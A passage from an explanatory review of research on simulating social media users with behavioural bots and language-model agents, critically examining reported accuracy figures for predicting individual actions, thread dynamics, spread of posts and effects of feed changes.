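Fine-tuning helped much less with predicting actions. The smaller model's average F1 rose from 0.331 to 0.355 with the better of the two training methods, while o3-mini, a commercial model not trained on the data, scored 0.344. With that same method, F1 rose from 0.528 to 0.622 in one cluster but fell from 0.191 to 0.126 in another.

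The test appears to have been small. In the first of those clusters, all five models' scores match multiples of 1/127 to four decimal places (0.6220 is 79/127). In the second, they match multiples of 1/183 (0.1257 is 23/183). The scores would fit this pattern if the models were tested on 127 and 183 examples and F1 here means the share of correct predictions, as one variant of F1 does. If so, the average gain of 0.024 could easily be due to chance.

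Follows make up 52% of all actions in BluePrint, or 67% excluding original posts. If the test examples had similar proportions and the score is the share of correct predictions, always guessing "follow" would have beaten every model's average score. The 0.355 shouldn't be compared with White and Shimorina's 0.64, because they grouped the actions differently, tested all 25 clusters and used the timestamps.

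### What 71.4% means

Zhang and colleagues also scored the choice of target, which makes their task harder in one respect. They gave every model the same input.

| Model | Right action | Right target |
|---|---|---|
| PsyMemBehav, 27 billion parameters | 71.4% | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 66.1% | 59.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.7% | 57.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.4% | 49.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (preview) | 62.8% | 51.6% |
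| GPT-5 | 61.8% | 58.8% |
| PsyMemBehav's base model, untrained | 56.6% | 47.9% |

Training on behaviour added almost 15 points to the base model's action accuracy, making a fairly small model more accurate than much larger commercial ones. Switching to a newer general-purpose model helps less reliably. GPT-5.4 is 4.3 points better than GPT-5 at picking the action, but the newer Gemini is slightly worse than the older one.

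Zhang and colleagues compare their bot only with other models, not with a baseline that always gives the same answer. If the three actions were equally common in the test, that baseline would score 33%, and 71.4% would be a strong result. If 65% of the cases were comments, always answering "comment" would come within a few points of GPT-5.4. Similarly, if most users react to the original post, a bot could predict targets quite well by always choosing that post.

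There is also no measured upper limit on accuracy. A person shown the same thread on two mornings might like it once and ignore it the other time, so even a perfect model of that person would make mistakes. Without knowing how consistent people are, one can't tell whether the 28.6% error rate reflects a weak bot or unpredictable users.

Predicting a user's behaviour also means predicting which post they react to and what they write. If both percentages cover the same recorded reactions, the bot got both the action and the target post right in at least 36.7% of them (71.4 + 65.3 − 100) and at most 65.3%. If the two kinds of error were independent, the figure would be about 47%. None of these figures take into account whether the bot correctly predicted what the user wrote.

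### Different platforms, different scores

The choice of platform can matter more than the choice of model. Li and colleagues tested nine language models on their multiple-choice questions about real users of three sites. When predicting the type of action, GPT-4o had an F1 score of 87 out of 100 on Twitter, 58 on Reddit and 26 on Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site. The number of action types probably explains some of the difference, since the dataset has eleven for Zhihu and five for Twitter. It can't explain all of it, because Reddit has only two and GPT-4o still scored lower there than on Twitter.

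Larger models weren't reliably better either. A 72-billion-parameter model scored 12 at identifying which item a Reddit user had reacted to, while a 10.7-billion-parameter model scored 27. Giving a model more of a user's history can also make its predictions worse. A later version of this work, *LLM-Based Behavior Prediction for Social Media Users with Continuous Memory* (Li, Dai and Zhou, 2025), attributes this decline to the models' difficulty in finding details in a growing record. Fine-tuning reduced the decline.

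A test can avoid the problem of unequal frequencies by including the same number of each action. *Can LLMs Simulate Social Media Engagement?* (Qiu, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) uses reactions to 200 popular tweets about COVID-19 vaccination from autumn 2020, with 1,330 each of retweets, quotes and "rewrites", meaning new tweets on the same subject posted within a week. Always guessing the same action is therefore right exactly a third of the time.

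Given only the popular tweet, the three language models tested scored between 33% and 35%, no better than guessing. With basic information about the user, the best of them, DeepSeek-R1, reached 53.2%. A fine-tuned version of BERT, a much smaller and older text model, reached 57.1%. The language models' main fault was answering "quote" far too often. BERT was trained on labelled examples, while the language models had only a prompt, so its lead is mostly evidence for training on behaviour, not for using small models.

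The 57.1% accuracy shows some ability to tell the three actions apart, but the bots shouldn't be expected to match it on X, where the three aren't equally common. Some of the rewrites may also not be reactions, because Qiu and colleagues found them by comparing texts, and the people who wrote them may never have seen the popular tweet.

### The posts people ignore

All of these tests leave out the posts a user scrolled past. White and Shimorina add that the posts in their data, which all got a reaction from somebody, may not be typical. Leaving out these cases can change the measured accuracy by a very large amount.

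Suppose a user sees 1,000 posts and reacts to 10, which is realistic given how rarely users of Greenwood and Garg's Bluesky feed liked a post. Suppose also that a bot has 90% sensitivity, so it flags 9 of the 10 posts that get a reaction, and 90% specificity, so it correctly leaves 891 of the other 990 unflagged.

| | User reacts | User scrolls past |
|---|---|---|
| Bot predicts a reaction | 9 | 99 |
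| Bot predicts nothing | 1 | 891 |

The bot flags 108 posts and is correct on 9 of them, or 8.3%. Its overall accuracy is 90%, which is worse than the 99% achieved by a bot that always predicts no reaction. For half of its flags to be correct, it would need a specificity of about 99.1%. If the user reacted to 50 posts instead of 10, the same bot would be correct on 45 of 140 flags, or 32%. The problem is therefore smaller for very active users, whom researchers tend to select.

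The existing datasets contain only the left-hand column of this table. Without the 990 ignored posts, the 99 false alarms disappear and the bot seems to be right nine times out of ten.

Predicting the type of action is even harder. If PsyMemBehav's 71.4% applied in this setting, which nobody has shown, the bot would predict the right action for about 6 of the 108 posts it flagged.

A bot like this could still be very useful for ordering a feed, because a post it flags is about eight times as likely to get a reaction as the average post. But a flag would be a bad basis for claiming that a particular person will respond to a particular post.

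In October 2025, Bluesky began telling operators of custom feeds when a user interacts with a post while using their feed, according to Greenwood and Garg. Comparing these records with the operator's list of posts served could identify the posts a user was shown but did not interact with, though only for people who use that feed.

### Sounding like someone and choosing like them

In the comment-prediction study by Schwager and colleagues, about 90% of the improvement in generated replies came from learning how people on X reply in general, rather than from information about the individual user. They measured how far the generated replies were from the real ones in meaning, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 2. Before fine-tuning, an English-language model with no information about the user had a distance of 0.615. Fine-tuning it on other people's replies reduced this to 0.418, and adding the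 user's history and a short biography reduced it to 0.397.

The remaining 10% isn't negligible. Word overlap between the fine-tuned model's replies and the real ones kept rising as the history grew to 29 past exchanges, with no clear sign of levelling off. But a reply can take the right form and still express the wrong attitude. When someone joked about a meeting that could have been an email, the real user laughed and said it was the story of their life, while the fine-tuned bot wrote, "You should be grateful you have a job."

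In Luxembourgish, fine-tuning cut one model's replies from three times the real length to about the right length, and increased their overlap with the real replies in short phrases. But it made the replies of all three models tested less similar to the real ones in meaning. Schwager and colleagues think the models' grasp of the language was too weak before fine-tuning. They tested only models of about 8 billion parameters, so larger ones may not have this problem.

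Other experiments also show that a model can get better at matching what a user says without getting better at predicting what they do. When Qiu and colleagues added examples of a user's past reactions to the prompt, DeepSeek-R1's replies matched the real user's stance 70% of the time, up from 63%, but its accuracy at predicting the user's action fell from 53.2% to 33.7%, about the level of guessing. Qiu and colleagues suspect that the models give too much weight to a few examples, and accuracy recovered somewhat for users with more examples.

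Zhang and colleagues found a milder version of this when they trained a smaller, 9-billion-parameter bot in stages:

| Training | Right action | Right target | Reply quality (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 51.6% | 38.8% | 35.6 |
| real behaviour only | 49.2% | 40.3% | 39.7 |
| real behaviour with reconstructed reasons | 53.6% | 46.6% | 43.4 |
| the same, then preference training | 59.5% | 48.2% | 48.8 |

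Training on behaviour alone improved the replies but made the choice of action slightly worse. Preference training, in which the score for the right action counts double, improved action accuracy the most. So a bot can learn to choose actions better, but it seems to need training aimed at that choice, not just at writing like the user.

The quality scores in the last column need some caution because a language model assigned them. Its instructions describe 40 to 59 as a weak match and 60 to 74 as a moderate one, and the highest-scoring model, the 27-billion-parameter PsyMemBehav, averaged only 59.7. Four other language models also ranked it first, but their average scores for its replies ranged from 47 to 73, so the ranking is more trustworthy than the score. Human raters gave 150 replies an average score close to the original judge's, but this doesn't show that the raters and the judge agreed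 about individual replies.

Style is likely to be easier to learn than actions, because each reply contains many words to learn from and a person's vocabulary and tone are fairly stable from day to day. A like or block is only one data point, and it may depend on things outside the log, such as whether Mara was in a hurry.

Fooling a stranger is also an easier test than predicting Mara's next action. Hundreds of different replies could pass as hers, and a stranger cannot know which one she would have written, or whether she would have replied at all. A prediction has to match the one thing she did. A bot that fools strangers 44% of the time may therefore be good enough to impersonate someone but nearly useless for forecasting what that person will do.

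## Can many bots together forecast how a post or topic will spread?

Bots that often mispredict individual users can still forecast a crowd's behaviour well if their errors are unrelated and the users don't influence one another much. Both conditions are hard to meet when forecasting spread on social media. Bots built on the same language model tend to make the same mistakes, and people share posts partly because others have.

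### Errors that cancel and errors that grow

Suppose 10,000 people see a post and each has a 10% chance of liking it. The post should get about 1,000 likes. Each person's bot estimates that chance and is typically off by 5 percentage points, as often too high as too low. If the errors are independent, they mostly cancel, and the bots' combined forecast is typically off from the expected 1,000 by only 0.05 × √10,000 = 5 likes. Random variation has a larger effect, because even with perfect estimates, the real total would typically miss 1,000 by √(10,000 × 0.1 × 0.9) = 30 likes, or 3%.

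Now suppose all the bots run on the same language model, which overestimates everyone's chance of liking the post by 2 percentage points. The forecast will be 200 likes too high, an error of 20%, and adding more bots won't reduce it.

Sharing makes things worse, because each share puts the post in front of new people. If 100 people share a post at the start and each share leads to R further shares on average, with R below 1, the expected total is

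100 / (1 − R)

With R = 0.8, the total is 500. If the bots share an eighth more often than real users do, R becomes 0.9 and the forecast doubles to 1,000. For a post with R = 0.2, the same proportional error would only raise the total from 125 to 129. Small errors therefore matter most for the posts that spread furthest, which are usually the ones people most want to forecast.

### DARPA's SocialSim programme

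DARPA tried to build large-scale forecasts of this kind in a programme called SocialSim, which is separate from the 2025 competition of the same name that White and Shimorina won. DARPA's *SocialSim*, a summary of the now completed programme, says the US government had relied on small teams of experts to speculate about how information might spread, and that the accuracy of their speculation was unknown. The agency wanted simulations that could help analyse adversaries' disinformation campaigns and get critical information to people during disaster relief.

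At the time, developers had to choose between top-down and bottom-up simulations. Top-down simulations model a population as a whole and treat its members as behaving more or less alike, so they scale easily but can miss important differences between people. Bottom-up simulations model each user's behaviour individually and derive the totals from it, but they were hard to run for large populations.

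Blythe and colleagues built the frequency-based bots described earlier for SocialSim's GitHub challenge. Teams received 30 months of activity data from the site and had to simulate February 2018, including who would do what, when, and to which repository (a project's store of code). Blythe's team simulated about 3 million agents taking 30 million actions on 6 million repositories. Smaller simulations, with tens or hundreds of thousands of agents, had given inconsistent and often misleading results. The full simulation took about 20 minutes on one computer with 64 GB of memory.

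They compared six kinds of agent. Three were variants of the frequency bot, and a fourth replayed the previous two weeks of activity with new dates. A fifth used the overall pattern of links between users and repositories to predict new links. The sixth chose a user, a type of action and a repository in turn, using probabilities measured across the whole site.

No agent was best on every measure, but those that did best overall simulated each user's actions using fixed frequencies from that user's past activity. Blythe and colleagues attribute this to the agents keeping each user's habits separate and to GitHub users changing their behaviour slowly. The link-prediction agent applied general rules to everyone, which added noise by giving each user a small chance of working on each of a great many repositories.

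On GitHub, users active in one month also produced about four in five of the next month's events, though they made up just over half of its active users. A bot that repeats their habits can therefore predict much of that month's activity, even if it can't predict what newcomers will do.

The method fails on new users and new repositories. A new user has no past frequencies to repeat, and new users produced almost 20% of events in the most recent months. New repositories made up 68% of those active in a month and received 38% of the events. Even among established projects, about 30% of the 500 most popular repositories were replaced each month, and replaying the last two weeks of activity predicted that list better than the frequency bots did. The popularity test also excluded anything created during the test month, which left out the hardest cases.

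Blythe and colleagues found that one month of data worked best for most of their agents, because older records described habits that people had since dropped. They consider GitHub slower-paced than Twitter and Reddit, so fixed frequencies would probably go out of date faster on those two platforms.

### Adding Reddit, Twitter and sudden bursts

In a later SocialSim challenge, teams had to predict how web addresses, malware names and software vulnerability identifiers would spread across GitHub, Reddit and Twitter over six weeks. *Massive Cross-Platform Simulations of Online Social Networks* (Murić, Tregubov and colleagues, 2020) describes the entry that performed best across a broad range of measures.

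When a Twitter or Reddit agent in Murić and colleagues' simulation becomes active, it receives a limited set of recent posts, and a trained classifier estimates whether the agent's user would react to each one. For Reddit posts, the classifier uses about 200 features, including the user's past interests, the post's keywords and how closely the two match. The logs didn't record which posts users had seen, so the team treated posts a user hadn't commented on as unlabelled examples, not as refusals.

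The researchers also found that agents acting at their own steady rates didn't reproduce sudden bursts of activity. To add these, they detected bursts in the training data and replayed a sample of them by activating many agents at once.

The learned agents scored 23% better on average than frequency-based ones on a measure of how audience sizes on different platforms rise and fall together. Combining learned agents with replayed bursts gave the best results on almost every measure of how information spread between platforms across the whole population. But replaying bursts didn't bring the number, size and length of simulated bursts closer to those of real ones. Randomly shuffled old data did relatively well on those measures.

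Murić and colleagues conclude that bursts are hard to predict without outside signals. Mara's log up to Monday might show how her town reacts to flood warnings, but it can't show that the river will flood on Thursday.

### When bots reply to one another

Zhang and colleagues tested whether bots could continue a real comment thread together. They placed simulated users in the same real threads, let them react to one another, and compared the results with the actual comment sections.

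| | Mutual replies | Stance gap | Replies to the most-addressed user | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real threads | 0.043 | 0 | 0.213 | 0 |
| PsyMemBehav, 27 billion parameters | 0.121 | 0.155 | 0.232 | 0.081 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.182 | 0.175 | 0.197 | 0.099 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.313 | 0.322 | 0.191 | 0.185 |
| GPT-5 | 0.375 | 0.496 | 0.226 | 0.233 |
| Qwen3.7-Max (preview) | 0.458 | 0.452 | 0.131 | 0.266 |
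| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.444 | 0.649 | 0.136 | 0.319 |

The mutual-reply score is the share of interacting pairs in which each user replies to the other. It is about 4% in real threads and 12% in those from PsyMemBehav, the best simulation. Zhang and colleagues compare the threads of general-purpose models to a group chat. The task has no option to do nothing, which probably adds to the excess replies, since people often read a reply without answering.

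The stance gap adds up the differences between the real and simulated shares of comments that are for, against or neutral. A gap of 0.155 means that about 8% of the simulated comments would need a different stance to match the real mix. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro, about 32% would need to change. The last column averages the gaps on these three measures and on the share of influence held by the five most influential users.

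A model that predicted individual actions well didn't always produce realistic threads. DeepSeek-V4-Pro was third best of these six models at choosing between a comment, like and repost (64.3% accuracy), but its threads were the least realistic. It was also the worst at choosing whom to react to (47.0% accuracy). Ranking the six models by how well they chose targets gives the same order as ranking them by the realism of their threads, except that GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 swap places. Six models are too few to establish a general rule, but the pattern makes sense because a reply to the wrong person changes both the shape of the conversation and what the next bot sees.

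The test starts from threads that already exist, so it doesn't show whether a new post would attract a conversation in the first place.

### Combining language models with diffusion models

One way to study a new post is to predict which users will engage with it. But running a language model for every user takes a lot of computing power, and many users have too little history to simulate well. *Integrating LLM and Diffusion-Based Agents for Social Simulation* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) addresses both problems with a hybrid called TriSim.

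TriSim starts with a diffusion model, a neural network trained on which users joined in with past posts. This model ranks every user by how likely they are to engage with the new post. A separate program then selects 1% of users for simulation, and a language model rates each one's likely interest from 0 to 10. TriSim converts the rating into an equivalent rank and combines the two:

score = 1 / (60 + diffusion rank) + 3 / (60 + simulation rank)

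Suppose Mara is 500th in the diffusion ranking, but the language model's rating of her is equivalent to 20th place. Her score is 1/560 + 3/80 = 0.039. The user who is first in the diffusion ranking gets only 1/61 = 0.016 if the language model didn't rate them, so Mara moves ahead. Language model ratings below 6 add nothing to a user's score.

The table shows what share of the people who actually engaged with a post appeared in each method's top 100. Weibo is a Chinese platform similar to Twitter, and KuaiRand is a dataset of reactions to short videos. AgentSociety is a simulator that runs a language-model agent for every user.

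| | Weibo | Zhihu | KuaiRand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion model only | 21.5% | 3.8% | 6.4% |
| Language model only, on the selected 1% | 14.2% | 3.9% | 2.2% |
| TriSim, using both | 21.1% | 4.7% | 7.2% |
| AgentSociety | 13.9% | 1.8% | 2.2% |

The combination does better than either part alone on two of the three platforms. Simulating everyone cannot replace a good diffusion model, and it also takes far more language-model calls. AgentSociety needed 12,494 calls per Weibo post, while TriSim needed 63, plus about 123 for preparation.

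On KuaiRand, TriSim's list is about 18 times better than a random one, but it still leaves out 93% of the people who engaged. The average Zhihu post in the data attracted about 12 people, and at TriSim's hit rate, a list of 100 would typically include fewer than one of them. Such a list could help a platform decide whom to show a post to, but it doesn't predict how many people will engage.

The test also wasn't a strict forecast, because Li, Guo and colleagues kept the test posts out of training but didn't split the data by date.

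### Accurate totals and shared biases

*MIDSim* (Liu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) did predict totals, and its results look much better. It simulated how news of a leak involving reviewers for ICLR, a machine-learning conference, spread on Twitter and the Chinese platforms Weibo and RedNote. Its language-model agents could find posts through followed accounts, notifications, recommendations and search. With the better of two language models on each platform, the simulated total was within about 2 to 5% of the real one. A standard model in which posts travel only along follower links was off by 62% on Twitter and 82% on RedNote.

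These small errors are weaker evidence of forecasting ability than they seem. The agents represented people who had taken part in the real spread, so the tests didn't measure whether the simulation could identify the many other users who would ignore the news. All three tests concerned the same event, which produced only 114 reposts on Weibo. The researchers also varied the settings by platform. At each opportunity, an agent had a 100% chance of being shown posts from followed accounts on Weibo and RedNote, but a 5.5% chance on Twitter. If they chose 5.5% by comparing results with the known total, the small error on Twitter shows only that the simulation can be adjusted to match a known result.

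A simulation can also predict the total correctly while misrepresenting what people say. In one RedNote discussion that Liu, Cao and colleagues examined, the simulated comments were mostly supportive or neutral and missed some of the opposition in the real thread.

*MOSAIC* (Liu, Le and colleagues, 2025) found a similar bias in a different simulator. Its agents aren't behavioural bots in the strict sense, because their personas came from survey answers instead of activity logs. The researchers showed 204 people and 204 matching agents the same 30 posts. People gave about 2.2 more likes per post and agents wrote about 1.9 more comments, but neither difference was statistically significant. People also shared posts slightly more often. The test shows that the averages were similar, but not that each agent reacted to the same posts as its human counterpart.

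In a separate simulation that began with 50 agents, false news didn't spread faster than true news, although earlier research on people found that it does. With GPT-4o and no fact-checking, agents shared 450 true posts 84 times (0.19 shares per post) and 50 false ones twice (0.04 per post). Liu, Le and colleagues suspect that safety training makes commercial models less likely to pass on doubtful claims. Every agent runs on the same model, so adding more agents wouldn't cancel out this error, and a simulation like this could seriously underestimate how far a rumour would spread.

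Asking the agents to explain their actions doesn't solve the problem, because their stated reasons are a poor guide to what they will do. In another run, with 161 agents and 4,249 posts, 78% of the reasons for ignoring a post were positive in tone, as were 13.5% of the reasons for flagging one as misinformation or otherwise objectionable. An analyst who used these reasons to explain why a post succeeded could easily be wrong.

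The agents' age, income, politics and post topics didn't significantly predict who became popular either. Liu, Le and colleagues think the feed may have been the reason. It favoured accounts that agents already followed, so accounts that gained followers early became more visible and gained still more.

### How predictable is popularity?

If the effects of early luck can grow like this, even a perfect model of every user might not predict which post will become popular. *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006) tested this idea by having the same songs compete in eight separate copies of a music market.

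The researchers recruited 14,341 people, mostly through a website for teenagers, and offered them 48 songs by unknown bands. One group saw only the names of the bands and songs. The second group could also see how many times earlier participants had downloaded each song. The researchers randomly divided this second group among eight "worlds", each with its own download counts, which all started at zero.

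Downloads were more unequal in every one of these worlds than in the group that chose independently. A song's share of downloads also varied more between worlds than between random halves of the independent group. Songs that were popular in the independent group rarely did badly in the worlds, and unpopular ones rarely did very well, but almost any other result was possible. In a second experiment, the researchers listed songs in order of popularity instead of placing them randomly in a grid, which is closer to a feed that puts popular posts at the top. Success became even more unequal and less predictable.

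More information about the songs or listeners wouldn't remove this uncertainty, since the worlds had the same songs and equivalent groups of people. Likewise, even with perfect bots, eight runs of a simulation could produce eight different hits. A forecaster should run the simulation many times and report the range of results rather than the top result from one run.

In *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems*, Martin, Hofman and colleagues (2016) studied the limits of predicting how many retweets a tweet containing a link would get, using only information available before it was posted. They used 852 million tweets from February 2015, training their models on the first three weeks and testing them on the last week.

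They measured success with R², the share of the variation in retweet counts that a model explains:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared prediction errors) / (sum of squared differences from the average)

R² is 1 for a perfect model and 0 for one that always predicts the average. Models using only information about the content had an R² below 0.05, even when that included how well the same link had done before. Basic facts about the author, such as the number of followers, raised it to nearly 0.2. Adding the author's average number of past retweets raised it to 0.42, or 0.48 on the tweets with the most complete data. As on GitHub, most of the accuracy came from a simple record of past behaviour, since the author's past average alone predicted almost as well as all the features combined.

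More than half of the variation was still unexplained. To estimate how much of it was chance, Martin and colleagues simulated 8 billion cascades (chains of sharing) on an artificial network of 7 million users. They knew exactly who started each cascade and how contagious the post was, meaning how readily users would share it. When all posts were equally contagious, at a level that matched real Twitter data, forecasts using this perfect knowledge had an R² of 0.93. When contagiousness varied by 15% around its average, R² fell to 0.60, even though the forecaster still knew each post's exact value. This is probably because more contagious posts have larger and more variable outcomes.

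Real forecasters must also estimate how contagious a post is. In a simulation where every post was equally contagious, increasing the error in that estimate from 20% to 30% lowered R² from 0.8 to below 0.6. These figures aren't universal limits, because the network was simplified and R² is sensitive to a few very large cascades. But they show that a forecast can fail badly even if the model has no large errors.

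Many of the more successful predictions rely on what Martin and colleagues call "peeking", which means waiting to see how a post does at first. A post with 500 retweets in its first hour will probably get many more. Peeking helps a marketer decide what to promote, but it doesn't help an author choose between two drafts.

Later work has changed some of the assumptions behind the 2016 study. Language models can use the full text of a post instead of a topic label, and TriSim's improvement on Zhihu suggests that this helps identify who will engage. Feeds also matter more than the 2016 study allowed, since posts in its artificial network travelled only between connected users. When Liu, Cao and colleagues removed one channel at a time, recommendations and search alone reproduced the spread on Twitter and RedNote better than followed accounts and notifications alone. The limit on prediction could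 therefore be higher or lower on today's platforms than it was in 2015. None of the language-model simulators discussed here has been tested comparably on the retweet counts of many new posts, so there is no evidence yet that they can beat 0.48.

The average spread of many posts is much easier to predict than the spread of any one post. Martin and colleagues describe an earlier Twitter model by Bakshy and colleagues that explained only about 34% of the variation in size between individual cascades. On average, though, its predicted and actual sizes matched closely, with an R² of about 0.98. Such a model can't be relied on to make one particular post go viral, but someone who sends out hundreds of posts could use it to raise their average reach, as long as the audience and the feed keep behaving as they did in the training data.

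## Do the bots still behave like users when the feed changes?

A bot can fit an activity log almost perfectly and still mispredict what users will do when the platform changes the feed. The old ranking system chose which posts people saw, so the log reflects both what they like and what they were shown. Compared with real experiments, simulations of feed changes have mostly got the direction of the effect right but have often been far off on its size.

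### Two models that fit the same log

Suppose a feed has two slots. On each of 1,000 visits, the top slot holds a local news story and the lower slot holds a joke. In total, the news stories get 40 likes and the jokes get 10.

In a "taste model", the difference in likes comes entirely from what users like. A news story has a 4% chance of a like and a joke has a 1% chance, wherever they appear. In a "position model", only one visitor in eight looks at the lower slot. If so, 125 people saw a joke and 10 of them (8%) liked it, so users like the jokes they see twice as often as the news they see.

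The platform is now thinking of filling both slots with jokes.

| Likes per 1,000 visits | Taste model | Position model |
|---|---|---|
| Old feed, news on top | 40 | 40 |
| Old feed, joke below | 10 | 10 |
| **Old feed, total** | **50** | **50** |
| New feed, joke on top | 10 | 80 |
| New feed, joke below | 10 | 10 |
| **New feed, total** | **20** | **90** |

Both models fit the log exactly, but the taste model predicts that likes will fall by 60% and the position model predicts that they will rise by 80%. Held-out data from another week of the old feed wouldn't show which is right, because both models would again predict 40 and 10. The platform could test them by swapping the two posts on a random sample of visits. On 1,000 such visits, the jokes would get about 10 likes if the taste model is right and about 80 if the position model is.

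*A Unified Causal Framework for Auditing Recommender Systems for Ethical Concerns* (2024) models each user as having a true rating for every item, although the log contains ratings only for items that the system recommended. *Do LLM-Driven Agents Exhibit Engagement Mechanisms?* (2026) points out that outsiders usually can't see which items were recommended.

At least one published bot may stop behaving like users when the feed changes. In *Don't Trust Generative Agents to Mimic Communication on Social Networks*, a model predicted whether X users would reply to a politician's post, with an F1 score of 0.98 in English. But the researchers treated every post in their collection that a user hadn't answered as a decision not to reply, even though many users had probably never seen those posts. If people mostly see politicians they follow, the model could score well just by learning which users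 see which politicians' posts. Its predictions would then be wrong once a new feed showed people different politicians.

Complete exposure records would fix only part of this problem. People may get tired of jokes after a week, or authors may write more of them once jokes get more likes, and a log from the old feed contains no examples of either reaction.

### Counterfactual bots on YouTube

*Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2024) tests whether YouTube pushes people towards partisan videos or whether viewers seek them out. It separates a person's choices from the recommender's influence by giving the recommender several bots that copy the same person. Viewing records aren't enough to answer the question because they omit the recommendations that people ignored. Scripted test accounts aren't enough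 either, because they don't show what a real person would have watched instead.

The bots were logged-in accounts that replayed real viewing histories instead of predicting what a person would watch, so they avoided the kind of prediction errors described in earlier sections. The histories came from a panel that recorded the desktop browsing of 87,988 people in the US between October 2021 and December 2022. The researchers selected 125 histories of 120 videos each, 32 from people who watched almost only centrist content and 93 from people with varying amounts of far-right viewing. Far-right histories made up 1.12% of the full sample, so a random selection of 125 would have included only one or two.

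For each history, four bots first watched the same 60 videos, which gave YouTube the same information about all of them. After that, they behaved differently:

- The control bot watched the person's next 60 videos.
- The "up next" bot always played the top video in the sidebar.
- The "random sidebar" bot picked from the first 30 videos in the sidebar.
- The "random homepage" bot picked from the first 15 videos on the homepage.

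YouTube's recommendations vary even for identical accounts, so the researchers ran each history 2.6 times on average. This produced 1,304 runs and about 641,000 minutes of viewing. They then compared the videos that the bots watched after the split:

preference = partisanship of the person's videos − partisanship of the rule-following bot's videos

Suppose the person's last 60 videos average 0.12, where 0 is centrist and higher numbers are further right, and the "up next" bot's videos average 0.05. The preference is the difference, 0.07, so the person chose more partisan videos than YouTube would have played. One standard deviation on this scale is 0.08.

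On average, all three rules led to less partisan viewing than the person's own choices. In a regression that accounted for viewing history, the baseline gap was 0.029 for "up next", 0.016 for the random sidebar and 0.047 for the random homepage. Each far-right video among the first 60 widened the gap by 0.002 to 0.003, so 20 of them would add about 0.04 to 0.06. The bots' paths hardly differed for centrist viewers. The gap didn't grow as the bots watched more videos, which is evidence against a gradual slide towards extremes.

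Earlier research had found that people who watch several far-right videos in quick succession go on to watch more partisan content. Hosseinmardi and colleagues compared such people with bots that had the same viewing history but then followed recommendations. After a burst, the people generally chose more partisan videos than the bots did. They conclude that a burst signals a change in the person's interests, not an overreaction by YouTube.

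A second experiment measured how quickly YouTube adjusts when someone's interests change. Bots replayed 30 or 120 videos from each of 44 people who had watched a substantial amount of far-right content, then switched to the history of a centrist viewer. Far-right videos almost disappeared from the sidebar within 30 to 40 videos of the switch, however long the earlier history was. The homepage adjusted more slowly, especially after the longer history, and still showed a few far-right videos after 90 centrist ones.

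These results are limited to desktop viewing on YouTube after its 2019 changes, and they come from bots that squeezed months of activity into two or three days. They also shouldn't be extended to other platforms, since *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections* reports a Republican skew in the content its bots were shown.

The people's histories already included videos that YouTube had recommended and they had clicked, so the experiment compares ordinary use of YouTube with blindly following its recommendations. It doesn't show what the same people would watch without any recommendations, or how they would respond to a new ranking system.

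Researchers can measure how users respond to a changed feed only by changing the feed for people. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* describes experiments in which participants chose up to five videos in a row. One recommender mostly offered videos from the same political side as the last video watched, and the other offered an equal mix. The choice of recommender had limited short-term effects on polarisation.

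### Changing the rules of a simulated platform

Outsiders can't change how Facebook or X ranks posts, and testing a bad design on live users may do harm. A simulated platform lets researchers compare several designs cheaply and under the same conditions, including ones no company would agree to try.

Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Can We Fix Social Media?*, built a platform with 500 language-model agents that could post about news headlines, repost and follow one another. The agents' personas came from a US election survey, not from activity logs. Each agent saw five posts from accounts it followed and five popular posts from other accounts. Within 10,000 steps, the agents had sorted themselves by party, with about 92% of follows staying within a political group (a score of −0.84 on an index where −1 means all follows do). The top tenth of agents had 75 to 80% of all followers.

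The researchers then tried six changes, each in a more extreme form than a real platform would be likely to adopt.

| Change | Followers of the top account | Main effects |
|---|---|---|
| none | 203 | |
| newest posts first | 56 | attention much more equal, but more partisan users gained relative influence |
| fewer heavily reposted posts | 132 | attention somewhat more equal |
| more posts from the other side | 188 | little change |
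| more empathetic and reasoned posts | 168 | slightly more follows across party lines and less advantage for partisan users, but attention slightly more concentrated |
| hidden follower and repost counts | 190 | more following and reposting, little else |
| hidden biographies | 192 | little change |

Larooij and Törnberg conclude that these problems may come from the basic structure of social media, and not mainly from ranking algorithms. Their results support this better for political sorting than for inequality. The original feed favoured popular posts, and when they removed this ranking advantage, the sorting remained but the inequality fell greatly.

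The sorting may also be partly an artefact of the language models. In *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations*, Roytburg and Ippolito (2026) cite earlier studies in which language-model agents in simulated human networks stuck to their own group too much. Larooij and Törnberg, who call their findings a starting point for further inquiry, got similar baseline results with two other language models, but those could share the same bias.

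### A simulation checked against one human experiment

*Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* compares an effect, not just a pattern, with human data. The researchers wanted to see which changes would increase engagement with reliable news. They generated 15,000 GPT-4o-mini agents and gave each one a new 40-post feed at each of 20 steps.

In the unmodified feed, news received 1.1% of the agents' actions. Adding two news posts raised this to 7.6%, and adding four raised it to 12.0%. Attributing the two added posts to celebrities raised it to 15.0%, and moving them to the top of the feed raised it to 40.8%.

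For comparison, the researchers used a field experiment by Yu and colleagues, who had increased the amount of news that YouTube recommended to people. They divided the rise in news engagement by the rise in news exposure, both in percentage points:

| | Rise in news share of feed | Rise in news share of viewing or reactions | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| People on YouTube | 11.99 | 16.29 | 1.36 |
| Agents, two added posts | 4.93 | 6.55 | 1.33 |
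| Agents, four added posts | 9.86 | 10.98 | 1.11 |

The bot result matches the human experiment in direction, and the ratio for two added posts matches too. But the four-post version is closer to the human experiment in how much news it added, and its ratio is 18% too low. The studies also measured different behaviours, watching YouTube videos in one and liking or reposting tweets in the other. The human result was already public, so the bot result wasn't a forecast.

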